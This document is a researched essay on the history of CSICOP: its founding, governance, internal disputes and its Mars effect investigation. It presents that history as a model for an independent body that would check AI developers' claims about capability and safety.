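# CSICOP as a model for an independent body that checks AI developers' claims

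## What was CSICOP, and why consider it as a model for checking AI claims?

The Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal, or CSICOP (pronounced "sigh cop"), was a private American organization that examined claims about astrology, psychic powers, UFOs and similar subjects. Paul Kurtz, a professor of philosophy at the State University of New York at Buffalo, founded it in 1976 with scientists, philosophers, writers and stage magicians. It published a magazine, the *Skeptical Inquirer*, gave journalists skeptical responses to paranormal claims, and helped similar groups form in other countries. CSICOP was a self-appointed body, meaning that it checked other people's claims without a mandate from a government, a university, a profession or the people making the claims.

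The companies that build the most capable AI systems are also the main source of information about what those systems can do and how safe they are. One possible remedy is a self-appointed body that checks the companies' claims, and CSICOP's fifty-year history provides evidence of how such a body behaves.

Most of that evidence comes from people with a stake in the matter. Kurtz chaired the Committee, and Kendrick Frazier edited its magazine for decades. George Hansen, who wrote a long critical study of it, works in parapsychology, the field CSICOP attacked most persistently. Jim Lippard has belonged to the skeptical movement since the 1980s and is at times one of its harsher critics.

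### How the Committee came about

Friends and opponents of CSICOP agree that American interest in the occult rose sharply in the early 1970s. Hansen (1992), in *CSICOP and the Skeptics*, called this a "tremendous upsurge", and Lippard (2025), in *Comment on Steve Novella's "Rethinking the Skeptical Movement" a decade ago*, described organized skepticism as a counter-movement to it. Kurtz (2001), in *Twenty-Five Years of Skeptical Inquiry*, named some of the period's popular books: Erich von Däniken's *Chariots of the Gods?*, about visitors from space in antiquity, Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision*, and a bestseller on the Bermuda Triangle. The astrologer Jeane Dixon and the Israeli performer Uri Geller, who said he could bend metal with his mind, appeared on television.

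Geller brought the first skeptics together. Ray Hyman, a University of Oregon psychologist who had performed magic since he was seven, told the story in a 1998 interview republished by the Skeptics Society (2015). In December 1972, a colonel at the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency asked Hyman to visit the Stanford Research Institute, where two parapsychologists were testing Geller. The colonel said Geller had made a ring stand on end, split and bend into the letter S without touching it, in front of a room of scientists. When Hyman pressed for details, it turned out the colonel had only heard about this. At the institute, Hyman asked who had watched the ring bend. Nobody had, and the researchers had heard the story from Geller. "Half the things I had heard about Geller, came from Geller himself," Hyman said. This is one participant's memory after about 25 years, but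 it describes a problem familiar to people who check claims.

Hyman put his findings into a thirteen-page letter to Martin Gardner, the author of *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*. A visitor copied the letter without telling Gardner, and within weeks it had circulated widely. It reached *Time* magazine and the magician James Randi, who posed as a reporter to watch Geller perform at the magazine's offices. *Time* published a debunking in early 1973. Hyman thought the article launched Geller's American career, an early warning that debunking someone can also publicize him.

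About a year later Randi, on tour with the rock group Alice Cooper, met Hyman in Portland and said he wanted to do something about Geller. They formed a small group with Gardner. Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist who published a newsletter called the *Zetetic*, asked to join. Hyman remembered the group's name as Scientists in Rationality, or SIR, a play on the initials of the Stanford institute. Hansen, who lists the same four members, calls it Resources for the Scientific Evaluation of the Paranormal (RSEP) and treats it as CSICOP's immediate predecessor. All four men were magicians. According to Hyman, none of them was an administrator, and the group talked a lot but did little.

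Kurtz was an administrator who edited *The Humanist*, the magazine of the American Humanist Association. In 1975, independently of the four, he organized a campaign against astrology. The campaign centered on a statement called "Objections to Astrology", which Kurtz drafted with the astronomer Bart Bok and the science writer Lawrence Jerome. *The Humanist* printed it in the September/October issue with the signatures of 186 scientists. Kurtz counted eighteen Nobel laureates among them in *CSICOP at Twenty* (1996), but nineteen in *The New Skepticism*.

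The statement's argument was mostly physical. In a passage reprinted in McGraw Hill's *multiple choice exercise 2 a*, Bok reasoned that ancient astrologers had no idea how far away the planets and stars are. Astronomers have since calculated the distances, which show that the gravitational and other effects on a newborn child are "infinitesimally small". That is a reason to think astrology implausible, but it doesn't test whether horoscopes come true. The statement carried weight largely because of who had signed it.

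The statement worked very well as publicity, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. *Ministry*'s *Your Horoscope Won't Help You* (1976) reports that the association sent the issue free to newspaper editors around the country, hoping they would reprint the statement. Its writer had thought astrology was a harmless parlor game until the statement and the essays published with it suggested otherwise. Kurtz concluded that scientists would support a larger effort covering all kinds of paranormal claims.

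He and Truzzi agreed in an elevator, according to Hyman, to form an organization, and Truzzi brought in the other members of his group. Hyman was somehow left off the guest list for the founding meeting. He got a late invitation and paid his own fare.

The meeting took place on the university's new campus at Amherst, outside Buffalo, during a gathering that ran from April 30 to May 2, 1976. Kurtz's histories present the gathering as a specially convened conference on "The New Irrationalisms: Antiscience and Pseudoscience", while Hansen describes it as the annual convention of the American Humanist Association. Both are partly right. National Capital Area Skeptics' *Skeptical Eye* (2026) explains that the title was the theme of the convention's second day, May 1, which skeptics now count as the Committee's birthday.

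CSICOP's connection to Kurtz's humanist association affected its reputation. The Committee soon incorporated separately, but critics accused Kurtz of using the scientists' prestige to advance the association's aims, according to the encyclopedia entry *Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal (CSICOP)*. Lippard recounted in *Skeptic* (2014) that Truzzi, who resigned in 1977, had wanted a clear separation between the two organizations.

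About 300 people attended, by Kurtz's count, and newspapers from the *Washington Post* to *Pravda* covered the event. The signers of his founding call included the philosophers W. V. Quine, Ernest Nagel and Sidney Hook, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the writer Isaac Asimov. Frazier (2010) recalled in *Martin Gardner and the Skeptical Movement Today* that Gardner had once been a lone voice, and that Kurtz had now brought him, Randi, Hyman and about fifty others together in one committee.

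Two passages in the call are in tension. Kurtz wrote that many people saw a "considerable need to organize some strategy of refutation", but he also promised that the Committee would reject no claim in advance of inquiry, and would examine claims "openly, completely, objectively, and carefully". A reader could take the first as a plan to campaign against claims and the second as a commitment to investigate them impartially. Truzzi and Kurtz were soon quarreling over which of these CSICOP should do.

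The idea had a European precedent. In January 1947, someone challenged a group of Belgian academics to prove the validity of radiesthesia, a practice akin to dowsing, and their tests came out negative. This led to discussion of a permanent committee to run controlled experiments on extraordinary claims, and seventeen people founded one in January 1949. They called it Comité Para, short for a French name meaning "Belgian Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Purported Paranormal Phenomena". It was founded partly to protect consumers, because psychics after the war were selling false hope to families whose relatives had gone missing.

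Kurtz took inspiration from the Comité Para. CSICOP's name is close to a translation of the Belgian committee's, and Kurtz's promise resembles the Belgian motto, to deny nothing a priori and affirm nothing without proof. He later described CSICOP as the first body made up mainly of skeptics, overlooking the Comité Para, which was twenty-seven years older.

### The gap that Kurtz set out to fill

Kurtz's case for a new organization began with his students. He wrote in 2001 that they confused astrology with astronomy and believed in psychic surgery and the Loch Ness monster, and that they had never encountered a scientific critique of these beliefs. His colleagues in the sciences were little help, because they kept to narrow specialties, universities discouraged interdisciplinary work, and most of these scientists did not know the facts about the claims. Curious readers had very little to consult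 apart from Gardner's book. The mass media had found that paranormal stories made money and ran them with hardly any dissent.

In Skepticblog's *Modern Skepticism's Unique Mandate* (2013), Daniel Loxton, a skeptic in the CSICOP tradition, reviews the movements that were already working on related problems. By 1976 the United States had atheist and humanist associations, professional science journalists, popularizers of science and a teachers' movement for critical thinking. But no one had the job of investigating whether particular paranormal claims were true. Loxton quotes Frazier's description of CSICOP as "a surrogate in that area for institutional science".

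The first issue of CSICOP's journal accordingly limited the Committee to empirical claims, which can be tested against evidence. The Committee would take no position on mystical or metaphysical claims. Loxton compares skeptics' work, when they keep to those limits, with the product tests in *Consumer Reports*.

There was a gap, but it was smaller than this account suggests. The Society for Psychical Research had been investigating such claims in Britain since 1882, and its American counterpart since 1885. Hansen adds the Parapsychological Association, a professional society founded in 1957 and affiliated with the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Kurtz knew about the older societies but discounted them because he thought they mainly attracted people already inclined to believe. In 1976 there was still no standing body of investigators who doubted the claims, but the need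 for one was more partisan than a need for someone to check the claims at all.

Government agencies also checked claims when they were about to spend money. The Defense Department sent Hyman to look at Geller. Earlier, the National Institutes of Health had put him on a committee to examine a woman in Flint, Michigan, who was supposed to read colors with her fingertips. A psychologist wanted a grant to study her, hoping to teach blind people to do the same. She reached through sleeves into a closed box holding three plastic chips, two of one color and one of another, and picked out the odd one. Over thousands of trials she had scored far above chance.

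The psychologist tightened his controls for the visitors, and her score dropped to chance. Hyman then asked to try it himself and got every answer right. He had spent the day watching the psychologist load the box and noticed that the odd chip always went in first. The psychologist was unaware of the habit, and the woman may have picked up the cue unconsciously.

Investigators who made checks like these answered a particular official's question and then stopped. The public learned of Hyman's report on Geller only because somebody copied a private letter. CSICOP's founders proposed to do such work continuously, on claims they chose themselves, and to publish what they found.

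In his opening address, Kurtz warned that "the forces of unreason" might engulf science itself. Truzzi told the *New York Times* that this alarm was "absolute nonsense" (Rensberger 1978, *Skeptics Criticized on Paranormal Issue*). He believed that some 99 percent of occultism was false, but he saw the new interest in it as a healthy sign that believers were turning from supernatural explanations to scientific ones. Loxton also sets aside the "rising tide" language, remarking that every generation of skeptics has thought its own moment uniquely urgent. The argument for having a checker holds even if Kurtz exaggerated the danger, because it requires only a steady supply of influential claims and a shortage of people able and willing to examine them.

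### Why AI developers' claims invite the comparison

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. When it announces a model, it usually publishes test results too, and it mainly makes two kinds of claims about the model. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do something, such as finish a programming job that would take a skilled engineer a day. A safety claim is a statement that a system will not do something harmful, or that the developer's safeguards work, for example that a model refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent, however they word the request.

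Developers often back a capability claim with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An outside evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence.

AI developers commonly test their own models, choose which results to publish, and sell the product. Some announcements concern models that the company has not released, so a reader who doubts the results cannot test the model. Investors still use developers' announcements to price shares, lawmakers use them to decide how strict a rule should be, and the public uses them to decide whether to trust a chatbot with a medical question.

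The resemblance to 1976 is an inference, and it concerns the position of the person who hears a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Many claims about AI capabilities are true, and anyone with an account can confirm some of them in an afternoon. But someone reading about an unreleased model is in roughly the same position as Hyman's colonel was with the ring. In both cases, the report is impressive and several respectable sources have passed it on, but it originates with the party that benefits from it.

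The fingertip experiment also has a parallel in AI testing. If a model was trained on text that included a benchmark's questions and answers, a high score may reflect memorization rather than the skill readers take it to show. The developer may be as unaware of the leak as the psychologist was of his habit with the chips. Finding such faults takes people who know how tests go wrong. CSICOP found many of its people among magicians, whom no university department would have thought to consult.

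CSICOP's original rule about scope also applies fairly easily to AI developers' claims. A checker that followed it could examine the claim "This model solves 90 percent of these problems," because evidence can bear on it, but would leave alone "Our technology will benefit humanity," which evidence can hardly test.

There appears to be no published proposal for a "CSICOP for AI", so the comparison is an exercise in institutional design. This report examines which parts of CSICOP were useful, which did damage, and how each would work in a body that checks AI developers' claims. Some outside evaluators already test frontier models, so a new body would have to offer something they do not.

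CSICOP is worth considering as a model partly because it had no legal powers and no right to see anything a claimant wished to hide. A self-appointed AI watchdog would begin in the same position. CSICOP's failures are also instructive. Lippard writes that the Committee repeatedly ran into problems of ethics, poor method and fraud among its Fellows and associates, and dealt with them only under outside pressure. Anyone who proposes to check AI companies has to expect questions about who will oversee their own work.

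CSICOP still operates, although in 2006 it dropped "paranormal" from its name and became the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry. Since 2015 it has been a program of the Center for Inquiry, a nonprofit based in Amherst, New York. It marked its fiftieth anniversary on May 1, 2026 (Center for Inquiry, *Committee for Skeptical Inquiry Celebrates Fiftieth Anniversary*, 2026), and held its annual conference in Buffalo that June.

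## Who ran CSICOP, and what did its founders disagree about?

Few of the famous scientists whose names appeared in CSICOP's magazine had any say in running the organization. The fullest description of its structure comes from Hansen, who quotes the bylaws and interviewed Kurtz and the executive director, Barry Karr, in 1991. His judgments call for caution because he was a parapsychologist writing about his field's chief opponent for readers on his own side, in the *Journal of the American Society for Psychical Research*. But his facts about the structure come mostly from the Committee's own papers and officers, and Lippard, a skeptic, confirms the most important of them.

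### Who had a vote

The bylaws gave financial and administrative power to a Board of Directors, and primary authority to its chair, Kurtz. In 1991 the Board had four members. Kurtz and Lee Nisbet were philosophers, Frazier was a journalist, and James Alcock, a psychologist, was the only scientist.

An Executive Council voted on policy. In March 1991 it had ten members, including all four directors as well as Gardner, Hyman, Randi and Philip Klass, an aerospace journalist who investigated UFO reports. Three of the ten were scientists, all psychologists. The Council had no women until Susan Blackmore, another psychologist, joined that year.

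Nobody else had a vote. Fellows were scientists, scholars and writers who lent the Committee their names and advice, and a second group, the Scientific and Technical Consultants, did much the same. The magazine listed 56 of each in the summer of 1990. The size of the membership is uncertain. Kurtz told Hansen that the published lists, which had 113 names in 1991, were nearly complete, but Karr told him on the same day that there were about 200 members. About six full-time and six part-time employees produced the magazine and a newsletter, answered inquiries, raised money and organized conferences.

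The leadership changed slowly. Hansen (2001), in *CSICOP and the Debunkers*, noted that Kurtz had by then been chairman for more than two decades, whereas the head of a scientific society typically serves for a year or two. Lippard likewise says that the Fellows still have no vote unless they also sit on the Executive Council, and he calls most of them "famous figureheads".

Under this arrangement CSICOP got things done, which the four magicians who preceded it had not managed. But very few people were able to overrule Kurtz, who was also president of Prometheus Books, the main American publisher of skeptical books. Lippard describes a case in which these roles overlapped. In 1994 he gave CSICOP's leaders a report on plagiarism by Robert Baker, a psychologist who wrote for the *Skeptical Inquirer* and published with Prometheus. Prometheus withdrew one of Baker's books, and Kurtz confirmed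 this in a letter. But the magazine ended its discussion in 1995 with an explanation from Baker that Lippard calls "transparently false".

### What each part supplied, and what it cost

CSICOP gained standing from its Fellows, who included the Nobel laureates Francis Crick and Murray Gell-Mann, as well as Carl Sagan, Stephen Jay Gould and B. F. Skinner. Hansen found that 28 of the 56 Fellows in 1990 held a college or university post. In the Committee's own survey of the magazine's readers, 54 percent had an advanced degree and 27 percent had a doctorate.

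Hansen thought a graduate student who saw such names would assume they belonged to authorities on the paranormal. Few if any of the most eminent had published research on it. An AI watchdog could borrow prestige in the same way by listing well-known computer scientists, and readers could fairly ask which of them had examined the model in question.

Hansen found thirteen magicians among CSICOP's past and present members. They knew how a performer can fool an honest and intelligent observer. Their skepticism was not typical of their profession, since 82 percent of the magicians polled in California in 1989 believed in extrasensory perception (ESP). They also had professional loyalties. Many mentalists, who perform mind-reading on stage, think a performer should claim real powers even without believing in them. Hansen writes that Gardner, Hyman and Randi knew this and rarely if ever criticized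 such performers in public. The mentalist Kreskin, who had claimed in a 1973 book to use ESP, appeared at CSICOP's 1991 convention as an authority on hypnosis.

Something similar could happen with AI, though this is an inference. The people best able to spot a flawed benchmark will often have worked for a developer, and may own its shares or hope to work there again.

The *History of CSICOP* lists four subcommittees, on astrology, health claims, parapsychology and UFOs. Hyman led the parapsychology subcommittee, and Klass led about nineteen investigators on the UFO subcommittee. In *My Personal Involvement* (2001), Kurtz conceded that there were too many UFO reports to investigate them all, so the subcommittee could only pick the most prominent and try to explain them. That is a sensible use of volunteers, but we can learn little from prominent cases about the reports nobody investigated.

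Local groups extended CSICOP's reach. The first began in Austin, Texas, in 1981, and the first that CSICOP approved as a chapter was the Bay Area Skeptics, in 1982. CSICOP lent the groups money, shared its subscription lists and sent speakers. By 2001 Kurtz counted about a hundred skeptics' organizations in 38 countries.

CSICOP couldn't control what these groups did. Hansen says Drew Endacott, a charter member of the Austin group, tried to start another in Philadelphia. He sent out letters saying he had CSICOP's backing and wanted people "willing to get dirty". Kurtz disavowed him and forbade him to use the Committee's name. Hansen says the vast majority of local members were far less radical, but the tone worried Hyman as well. In 1987 he wrote an article advising the groups to follow "the principle of charity", taking an opponent's argument in its most reasonable form. He expected many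 of his fellow critics to find the idea "unpalatable".

Some of the local groups' attacks led to lawsuits, and in spring 1987 CSICOP began to describe the groups as "independent and autonomous". Mark Plummer, then its executive director, later said that they had been so since 1982, but CSICOP still called them affiliates in its July 1986 newsletter. A Caltech magazine article, *Ghostbusters!*, also described the Southern California Skeptics as affiliated with CSICOP. Hall (2000), in *Folklore and the Rise of Moderation Among Organized Skeptics*, a folklorist's study of two local groups, maintains that the groups were never formally affiliated. Whatever the legal position, an outsider could easily have taken a local group for a branch of CSICOP. CSICOP could withdraw its name from a group that misbehaved, but usually only after the group had already done harm.

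The Southern California Skeptics looked like the strongest of these groups. Thirteen of its eighteen board members and advisers had doctorates, and it enlisted 72 Nobel laureates for a court brief against a Louisiana law promoting creationism. Al Seckel, one of its founders, was its executive director. People around him believed that he had ties to Caltech and had been a teaching assistant in Sagan's class at Cornell, according to Mark Oppenheimer's Tablet profile *The Illusionist*.

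Seckel was also a CSICOP consultant and sat on its lecture subcommittee with Kurtz and Hyman. The *Skeptical Inquirer* listed him as a "physicist" for several years, until early 1991. *Al Seckel exposed* (Lippard, 2015) points out that he had no degree in physics. When Hansen published his study in 1992, the Committee had still not commented publicly on the affair. Its members had prided themselves on exposing impostors, but either nobody had checked Seckel's credentials or nobody had acted on what they found.

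The California group disbanded, and some of its members moved to the Skeptics Society, which the historian of science Michael Shermer founded in the early 1990s. A review of Shermer's *Why People Believe Weird Things* (1997) describes his society as partly competing with CSICOP for money and patrons.

### The quarrel over the magazine

CSICOP began with two chairmen, Kurtz and Truzzi. Truzzi also edited its journal, then called *The Zetetic* after his newsletter. Dana Richards, who edited *Dear Martin / Dear Marcello*, a collection of Truzzi's correspondence with Gardner, notes that Truzzi's positions before CSICOP seem less conciliatory than those he took after leaving it. In a 1975 letter quoted in the collection, Truzzi told Randi, about scientists whom psychics had duped, "You were far kinder than I would have been." Richards also notes that plans for an improved *Zetetic* were under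 way before Kurtz became involved.

Truzzi produced two issues of the magazine. He wanted to study the occult revival, in a scholarly journal where people who made paranormal claims and people who doubted them would answer one another. Gardner wanted to fight the revival with "a nonscholarly, nonacademic, bad-tempered magazine", a phrase from a letter that Mörck (2018) quotes in a review of *Dear Martin / Dear Marcello*.

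Kurtz argued that hundreds and perhaps thousands of publications favored the paranormal, and that skeptics were "virtually the lone dissenting voice". The Council found Truzzi's dialogues "interesting and perhaps useful", but its members preferred to devote their pages to "the neglected skeptical case". They were willing to debate believers if skeptics set the agenda.

In his earlier history, available from the Center for Inquiry (1996), Kurtz wrote that Truzzi resigned after a vote of no confidence, a detail he left out of that later account. Truzzi gave up the editorship and the co-chairmanship on August 10, 1977, and left CSICOP altogether on October 29. The Skeptics Society quotes his resignation letter, in which he said he disagreed with his colleagues about "a truly scientific attitude" and "a democratic structure within our Committee", so the quarrel was partly about who had a vote.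 Mörck adds that Truzzi and Kurtz apparently clashed personally from the start. Mörck's review appeared in the journal of the Society for Scientific Exploration, which Truzzi helped to found.

The Council unanimously chose Frazier as the new editor, and the magazine became the *Skeptical Inquirer*. Hansen found its tone more aggressive, and it later ran cartoons mocking the people it discussed. Nisbet, then the executive director, told *Science* in 1977 that scientists had a duty to show that paranormal beliefs are "utterly screwball". This is hard to reconcile with Kurtz's promise not to reject any claim before inquiry.

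Truzzi and Kurtz were still arguing in the *New York Times* the following summer. Truzzi told Rensberger that CSICOP was "tarring everybody with the same brush", and that some of its targets belonged to what he called a protoscience, a field that seeks scientific tests of its claims but has not yet established them. Kurtz replied that CSICOP did want fair investigations, but that when a paranormal claim won wide belief, it was important that "the skeptical position also get media attention".

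In practice, they disagreed about timing. Truzzi wanted to build a credible body of contrary evidence before denouncing anything in public, but Kurtz thought the public needed to hear from skeptics while a claim was still in the news.

### Referee or advocate

Truzzi started a rival journal, *Zetetic Scholar*, in 1978. In its opening editorial, he compared science to a court in which CSICOP was a lawyer for scientific orthodoxy. He thought that role was appropriate, since both sides of a dispute need lawyers, but he wanted *Zetetic Scholar* to be a "friend of the court", who helps the court reach a sound decision without arguing for either side. Truzzi did not claim to be neutral. He put the burden of proof on the person making a claim, and he thought more extraordinary claims needed stronger proof.

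An article by Laurent Beauregard in the first issue shows what a referee can contribute. Beauregard used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to find out where skeptics and believers part ways. He assumed that if a paranormal claim were true, the reported evidence would be certain to appear. The probability of the claim after the evidence, *P*, then depends on two numbers:

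*P* = *A* / (*A* + (1 − *A*) × *L*)

Here *A* is the probability that the claim is true before anyone looks at the evidence. *L* is the probability that the same evidence would turn up if the claim were false, for example because of error or fraud.

Suppose a skeptic sets *A* at one in a thousand and *L* at one half. *P* is then about one in 500, so the evidence has hardly mattered. A believer who sets *A* at one half and *L* at one in a hundred gets a *P* of 99 percent. Both have reasoned correctly. Beauregard also noted that the skeptic's choices make a paranormal claim almost impossible to confirm, while the believer's choice of *A* makes it impossible to refute, because even worthless evidence, with *L* equal to one, leaves *P* at one half. He thought the two sides could discuss both numbers. They could also work together on tighter experimental controls, which can lower *L*.

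Truzzi recruited editors from both camps. *Zetetic Scholar* (1980) lists among its consulting editors Alcock, who was later on CSICOP's Board, and the parapsychologist Charles Tart. After the first issue, parapsychologists complained about the journal's long reading lists of debunking books, while critics of the paranormal found it too soft. In *Editorial*, Truzzi (1978) suggested that complaints from both sides might mean the journal was serving its purpose. Such complaints could also mean that the editor was wrong about both sides.

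*Zetetic Scholar* brought opponents together. Its final issue, in 1987, carried a report of an experiment on remote viewing, the supposed ability to see distant places by psychic means. Hyman ran the experiment with the sociologist James McClenon, and the paper's title described them as "a Skeptic and a Believer". Hansen knew of no other ESP experiment published by any of the three scientists on CSICOP's Council.

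Truzzi's journal must have had few readers. He started it with minimal resources and published only eleven issues, some of them double issues, in about nine years. CSICOP's *Skeptical Inquirer* had more than 35,000 subscribers by the early 1990s.

Gardner thought Truzzi was using the journal for revenge. Truzzi answered that more readers complained he was too easy on "Kurtz & Co." In one letter, Gardner called Truzzi "fond of sitting on the fence with respect to outlandish claims". Their friendship soured in 1981, when Truzzi tried to find out why CSICOP had expelled Dennis Rawlins, a member of its Council. Truzzi became known for the word "pseudo-skepticism", by which he meant denying a claim without evidence and calling that denial doubt.

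CSICOP had gained an audience and a message that journalists could use, but much of the disagreement had disappeared from its own pages. Hansen found that the *Skeptical Inquirer* almost never published full articles by CSICOP's critics, although *Fate*, a popular magazine friendly to the paranormal, had printed articles by fourteen current or former CSICOP members. The Committee did sometimes give opponents a platform elsewhere. In 1994, for example, it invited the psychiatrist John Mack, who believed his patients' accounts of abduction by aliens, to argue his case at its convention.

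A body that checks AI developers would have to make the same choice. Kurtz's argument about exposure applies fairly well, since developers can announce their results worldwide and a checker has little reason to give them equal space. But a checker may also need their cooperation, such as access to an unreleased model, and they are more likely to give it to someone they regard as a referee. Truzzi's rule of evidence first has a drawback too, because investors and lawmakers may act on an announcement long before a careful test is finished. These are inferences from a dispute about astrology and psychics, but neither man's position depended on the subject.

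### The humanist connection

CSICOP had ties to secular humanism, so critics could object that its leaders had settled their conclusions in advance. Hansen argued more cautiously that members' views on religion had "clearly influenced the organization". He listed 29 members, more than a quarter of the official membership, who had publicly described themselves as atheists or as not believing in God. Kurtz also chaired the Council for Democratic and Secular Humanism, which promoted ethics without religion, and edited its magazine, *Free Inquiry*. Four of its five associate editors had some affiliation with CSICOP.

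The two organizations shared a building and some of their staff. On a visit in 1991, Hansen sat near the photocopier and several times heard employees ask which organization to charge for their copies.

Kurtz replied that the Committee's original limit to testable claims also applied to religion, so the Committee would examine a religious claim only if there were "empirical or experimental means" of evaluating it. Under that rule, it could investigate a statue said to weep but not the existence of God.

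The rule is a good one, and it partly answers the objection, because an atheist and a priest can run the same test on a statue and get the same result. Not everyone at CSICOP shared Kurtz's outlook, either. Gardner believed in God and in the power of prayer. Hansen himself acknowledges that several psychical researchers were atheists or humanists, so a person's religious views don't determine what they conclude about ESP. But the rule can't show that investigators will choose their cases fairly or publish results they dislike.

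An AI watchdog would probably face a similar complaint if its leaders also campaigned to halt AI development or to speed it up. Even if it limited itself to testable claims, as Kurtz did, it would still have to persuade people that it would report results its leaders didn't like.

Many skeptics disliked the humanist connection too. In 1997 Kurtz invited the leaders of local groups to Buffalo and proposed educational centers that skeptics and secular humanists would share, along with formal affiliation with both movements. Hall reports that all but two of the skeptics' groups present turned him down, because their leaders expected to lose members if they were tied to an atheist organization. In 1998, leaders of eleven American groups and one Taiwanese group wrote to protest an article in the *Skeptical Inquirer* that they considered anti-Christian.

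## What happened when CSICOP tested a claim itself?

CSICOP's largest scientific investigation concerned a claim that champion athletes tend to be born when Mars is in certain parts of the sky. Kurtz and two colleagues ran two tests of it in the late 1970s. The argument over how they reported the results went on for years afterward. CSICOP expelled one member, for reasons still in dispute, and another resigned. In 1981 CSICOP adopted a policy against sponsoring research, and in 1983 Kurtz and his two colleagues withdrew part of what they had published.

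Nearly everyone who wrote about the affair had taken part in it. *Skeptics and the "Mars Effect"* (Lippard, 1997) puts their letters and articles in date order, so readers can compare what people remembered with what they wrote at the time.

### The claim about Mars

The French psychologists Michel and Françoise Gauquelin rejected ordinary horoscopes. They divided the daily path of Mars across the sky into twelve sectors and looked up where the planet was when 2,088 European sports champions were born. For 21.6 percent of the champions, Mars was in one of two "key sectors", just above the eastern horizon or just past its highest point.

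If Mars had nothing to do with sport, about two births in twelve, or 16.7 percent, should fall in two of the twelve sectors. The true figure is slightly higher because people in general are born a little more often when Mars is rising. Mars appears near the sun in the sky more often than not, and more babies are born around dawn. The Gauquelins allowed for this and expected 17.2 percent.

The Comité Para, the Belgian committee that inspired Kurtz, had already tested the claim on Belgian athletes and found roughly the rate the Gauquelins predicted. It refused to accept the result as confirmation, arguing that the Gauquelins had miscalculated the rate expected by chance and that non-athletes might show the same "Mars effect".

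Kurtz came into the dispute through "Objections to Astrology", a statement published in *The Humanist*. The same issue contained an article by Lawrence Jerome, who wrongly accused Michel Gauquelin of misusing statistics. According to Dennis Rawlins, an astronomer who soon joined CSICOP's Executive Council, Gauquelin hinted at legal action. Kurtz printed Gauquelin's reply in the January/February 1976 issue, along with a challenge from Marvin Zelen, a statistician at Buffalo who later moved to Harvard.

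### Zelen's challenge

Zelen proposed a test with a control group, which he promised would give "unambiguous corroboration or disconfirmation". The Gauquelins would find ordinary people born at about the same times and places as some of their champions. If Mars had been in the key sectors for about 22 percent of the ordinary people too, the effect had nothing to do with sport. If the figure was about 17 percent, the Belgian objection failed.

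Rawlins saw a danger in relying on a control group, which can show whether the expected rate is right but not whether somebody has picked the champions in a biased way. If the list of champions was faulty, the ordinary people would still come out at 17 percent and the Gauquelins would appear to have won. According to Lippard, Rawlins warned George Abell by telephone on December 6, 1975, and Kurtz and Zelen by telephone in early 1976. Abell was an astronomer at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was working with Kurtz and Zelen. Kurtz later denied that Rawlins had warned him.

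The Gauquelins accepted the challenge. They could get suitable records for only 303 of the champions, but they matched these with 16,756 ordinary people. Mars was in the key sectors for 21.8 percent of the 303 champions and 16.4 percent of the ordinary people.

To judge such figures, we need to know how far chance alone can move a percentage. The usual measure is the standard error of a proportion:

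*SE* = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the expected rate and *n* is the number of people. For 303 people and an expected rate of 17.2 percent, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. The champions' rate was 4.6 points above expectation, so *z*, the number of standard errors between the result and the expected rate, is about 2.1. For all 2,088 champions, the standard error is 0.83 points and *z* is about 5.4.

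By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that far from expectation less than 5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a *z* of about 2. The 303 champions' *z* of 2.1 just met this standard, since chance would produce a result at least that extreme about three times in a hundred. Chance could hardly explain the full sample's *z* of 5.4, which it would produce less than once in ten million times.

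A test also needs a large enough sample to detect a real effect. The table uses the Gauquelins' more exact figure, 21.65 percent, as the assumed true rate for champions.

| Champions tested | Standard error (points) | Rate needed for significance | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 24.6% | about 1 in 4 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 22.4% | about 2 in 5 |
| 303 | 2.2 | 21.4% | about 1 in 2 |
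| 2,088 | 0.8 | 18.8% | over 99 in 100 |

Zelen had suggested using 100 or 200 champions and planned to check whether their rate was higher than that of the ordinary people. With 100, he would have missed a real effect about three times in four. According to Kammann's *The True Disbelievers* (1982), the Gauquelins noticed this and sent him a mathematical proof. Richard Kammann, a psychologist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, did not believe in the Mars effect either, and was a CSICOP Fellow until he left because of the affair.

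The number of champions did not affect the result for ordinary people. The sample included 16,756 ordinary people, which gave a standard error of about 0.3 points, so chance could not have reduced a true rate of 22 percent to 16.4 percent. The Belgian objection had therefore failed. Either Mars had some connection with sporting success, or something was wrong with the list of champions.

### How the skeptics read the result

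Abell understood this, and on April 29, 1977 he wrote to Kurtz that the Gauquelins' calculation had "in a sense" been vindicated and suggested getting on with a fresh test on American athletes. But the article that he, Zelen and Kurtz published in *The Humanist* that November concentrated on the 303 champions, whom the Gauquelins had used only to find the control group, and did not discuss the overall result for ordinary people.

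The three men split these champions by region. The key-sector rate was 32 percent for Paris, 21 percent for the rest of France and 15 percent for Belgium. The Paris figure alone was significantly higher than the rate for ordinary people, so they concluded that the effect appeared only in Paris.

This was a mistake in elementary statistics. When a sample is split, each part has a larger standard error and needs a more extreme rate to reach significance. A group of 50 would need about 28 percent. The 21 percent for France outside Paris was very close to what the Gauquelins had predicted, and it failed to reach significance because the group was small. Showing that the effect differs between regions requires comparing the regions with one another. Rawlins did this, as did Eric Tarkington in an astrological journal, and neither found a significant difference. Months before publication, Michel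 Gauquelin had shown Zelen that splitting the Paris sample into seven could make the effect disappear there too.

The authors also dropped the nine women among the champions. Mars had been in a key sector for three of them, so removing the women left 294 men, of whom 63, or 21.4 percent, had Mars in a key sector. Kammann compared Zelen's first, private analysis with the published one, and found that the probability of getting such a result by chance had risen from 0.02 to 0.04 for the whole group, and from 0.06 to 0.09 for France outside Paris. Kurtz, Zelen and Abell (1979), in *Results of the U.S. Test of the "Mars Effect" Are Negative*, explained that women had had fewer opportunities in sport, and that it seemed wrong to compare a nearly all-male group of champions with a control group that was half female. This would have been a good reason to leave women out before anyone had seen the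 data, but it invited suspicion because it came afterwards, from people who had hoped for a different result.

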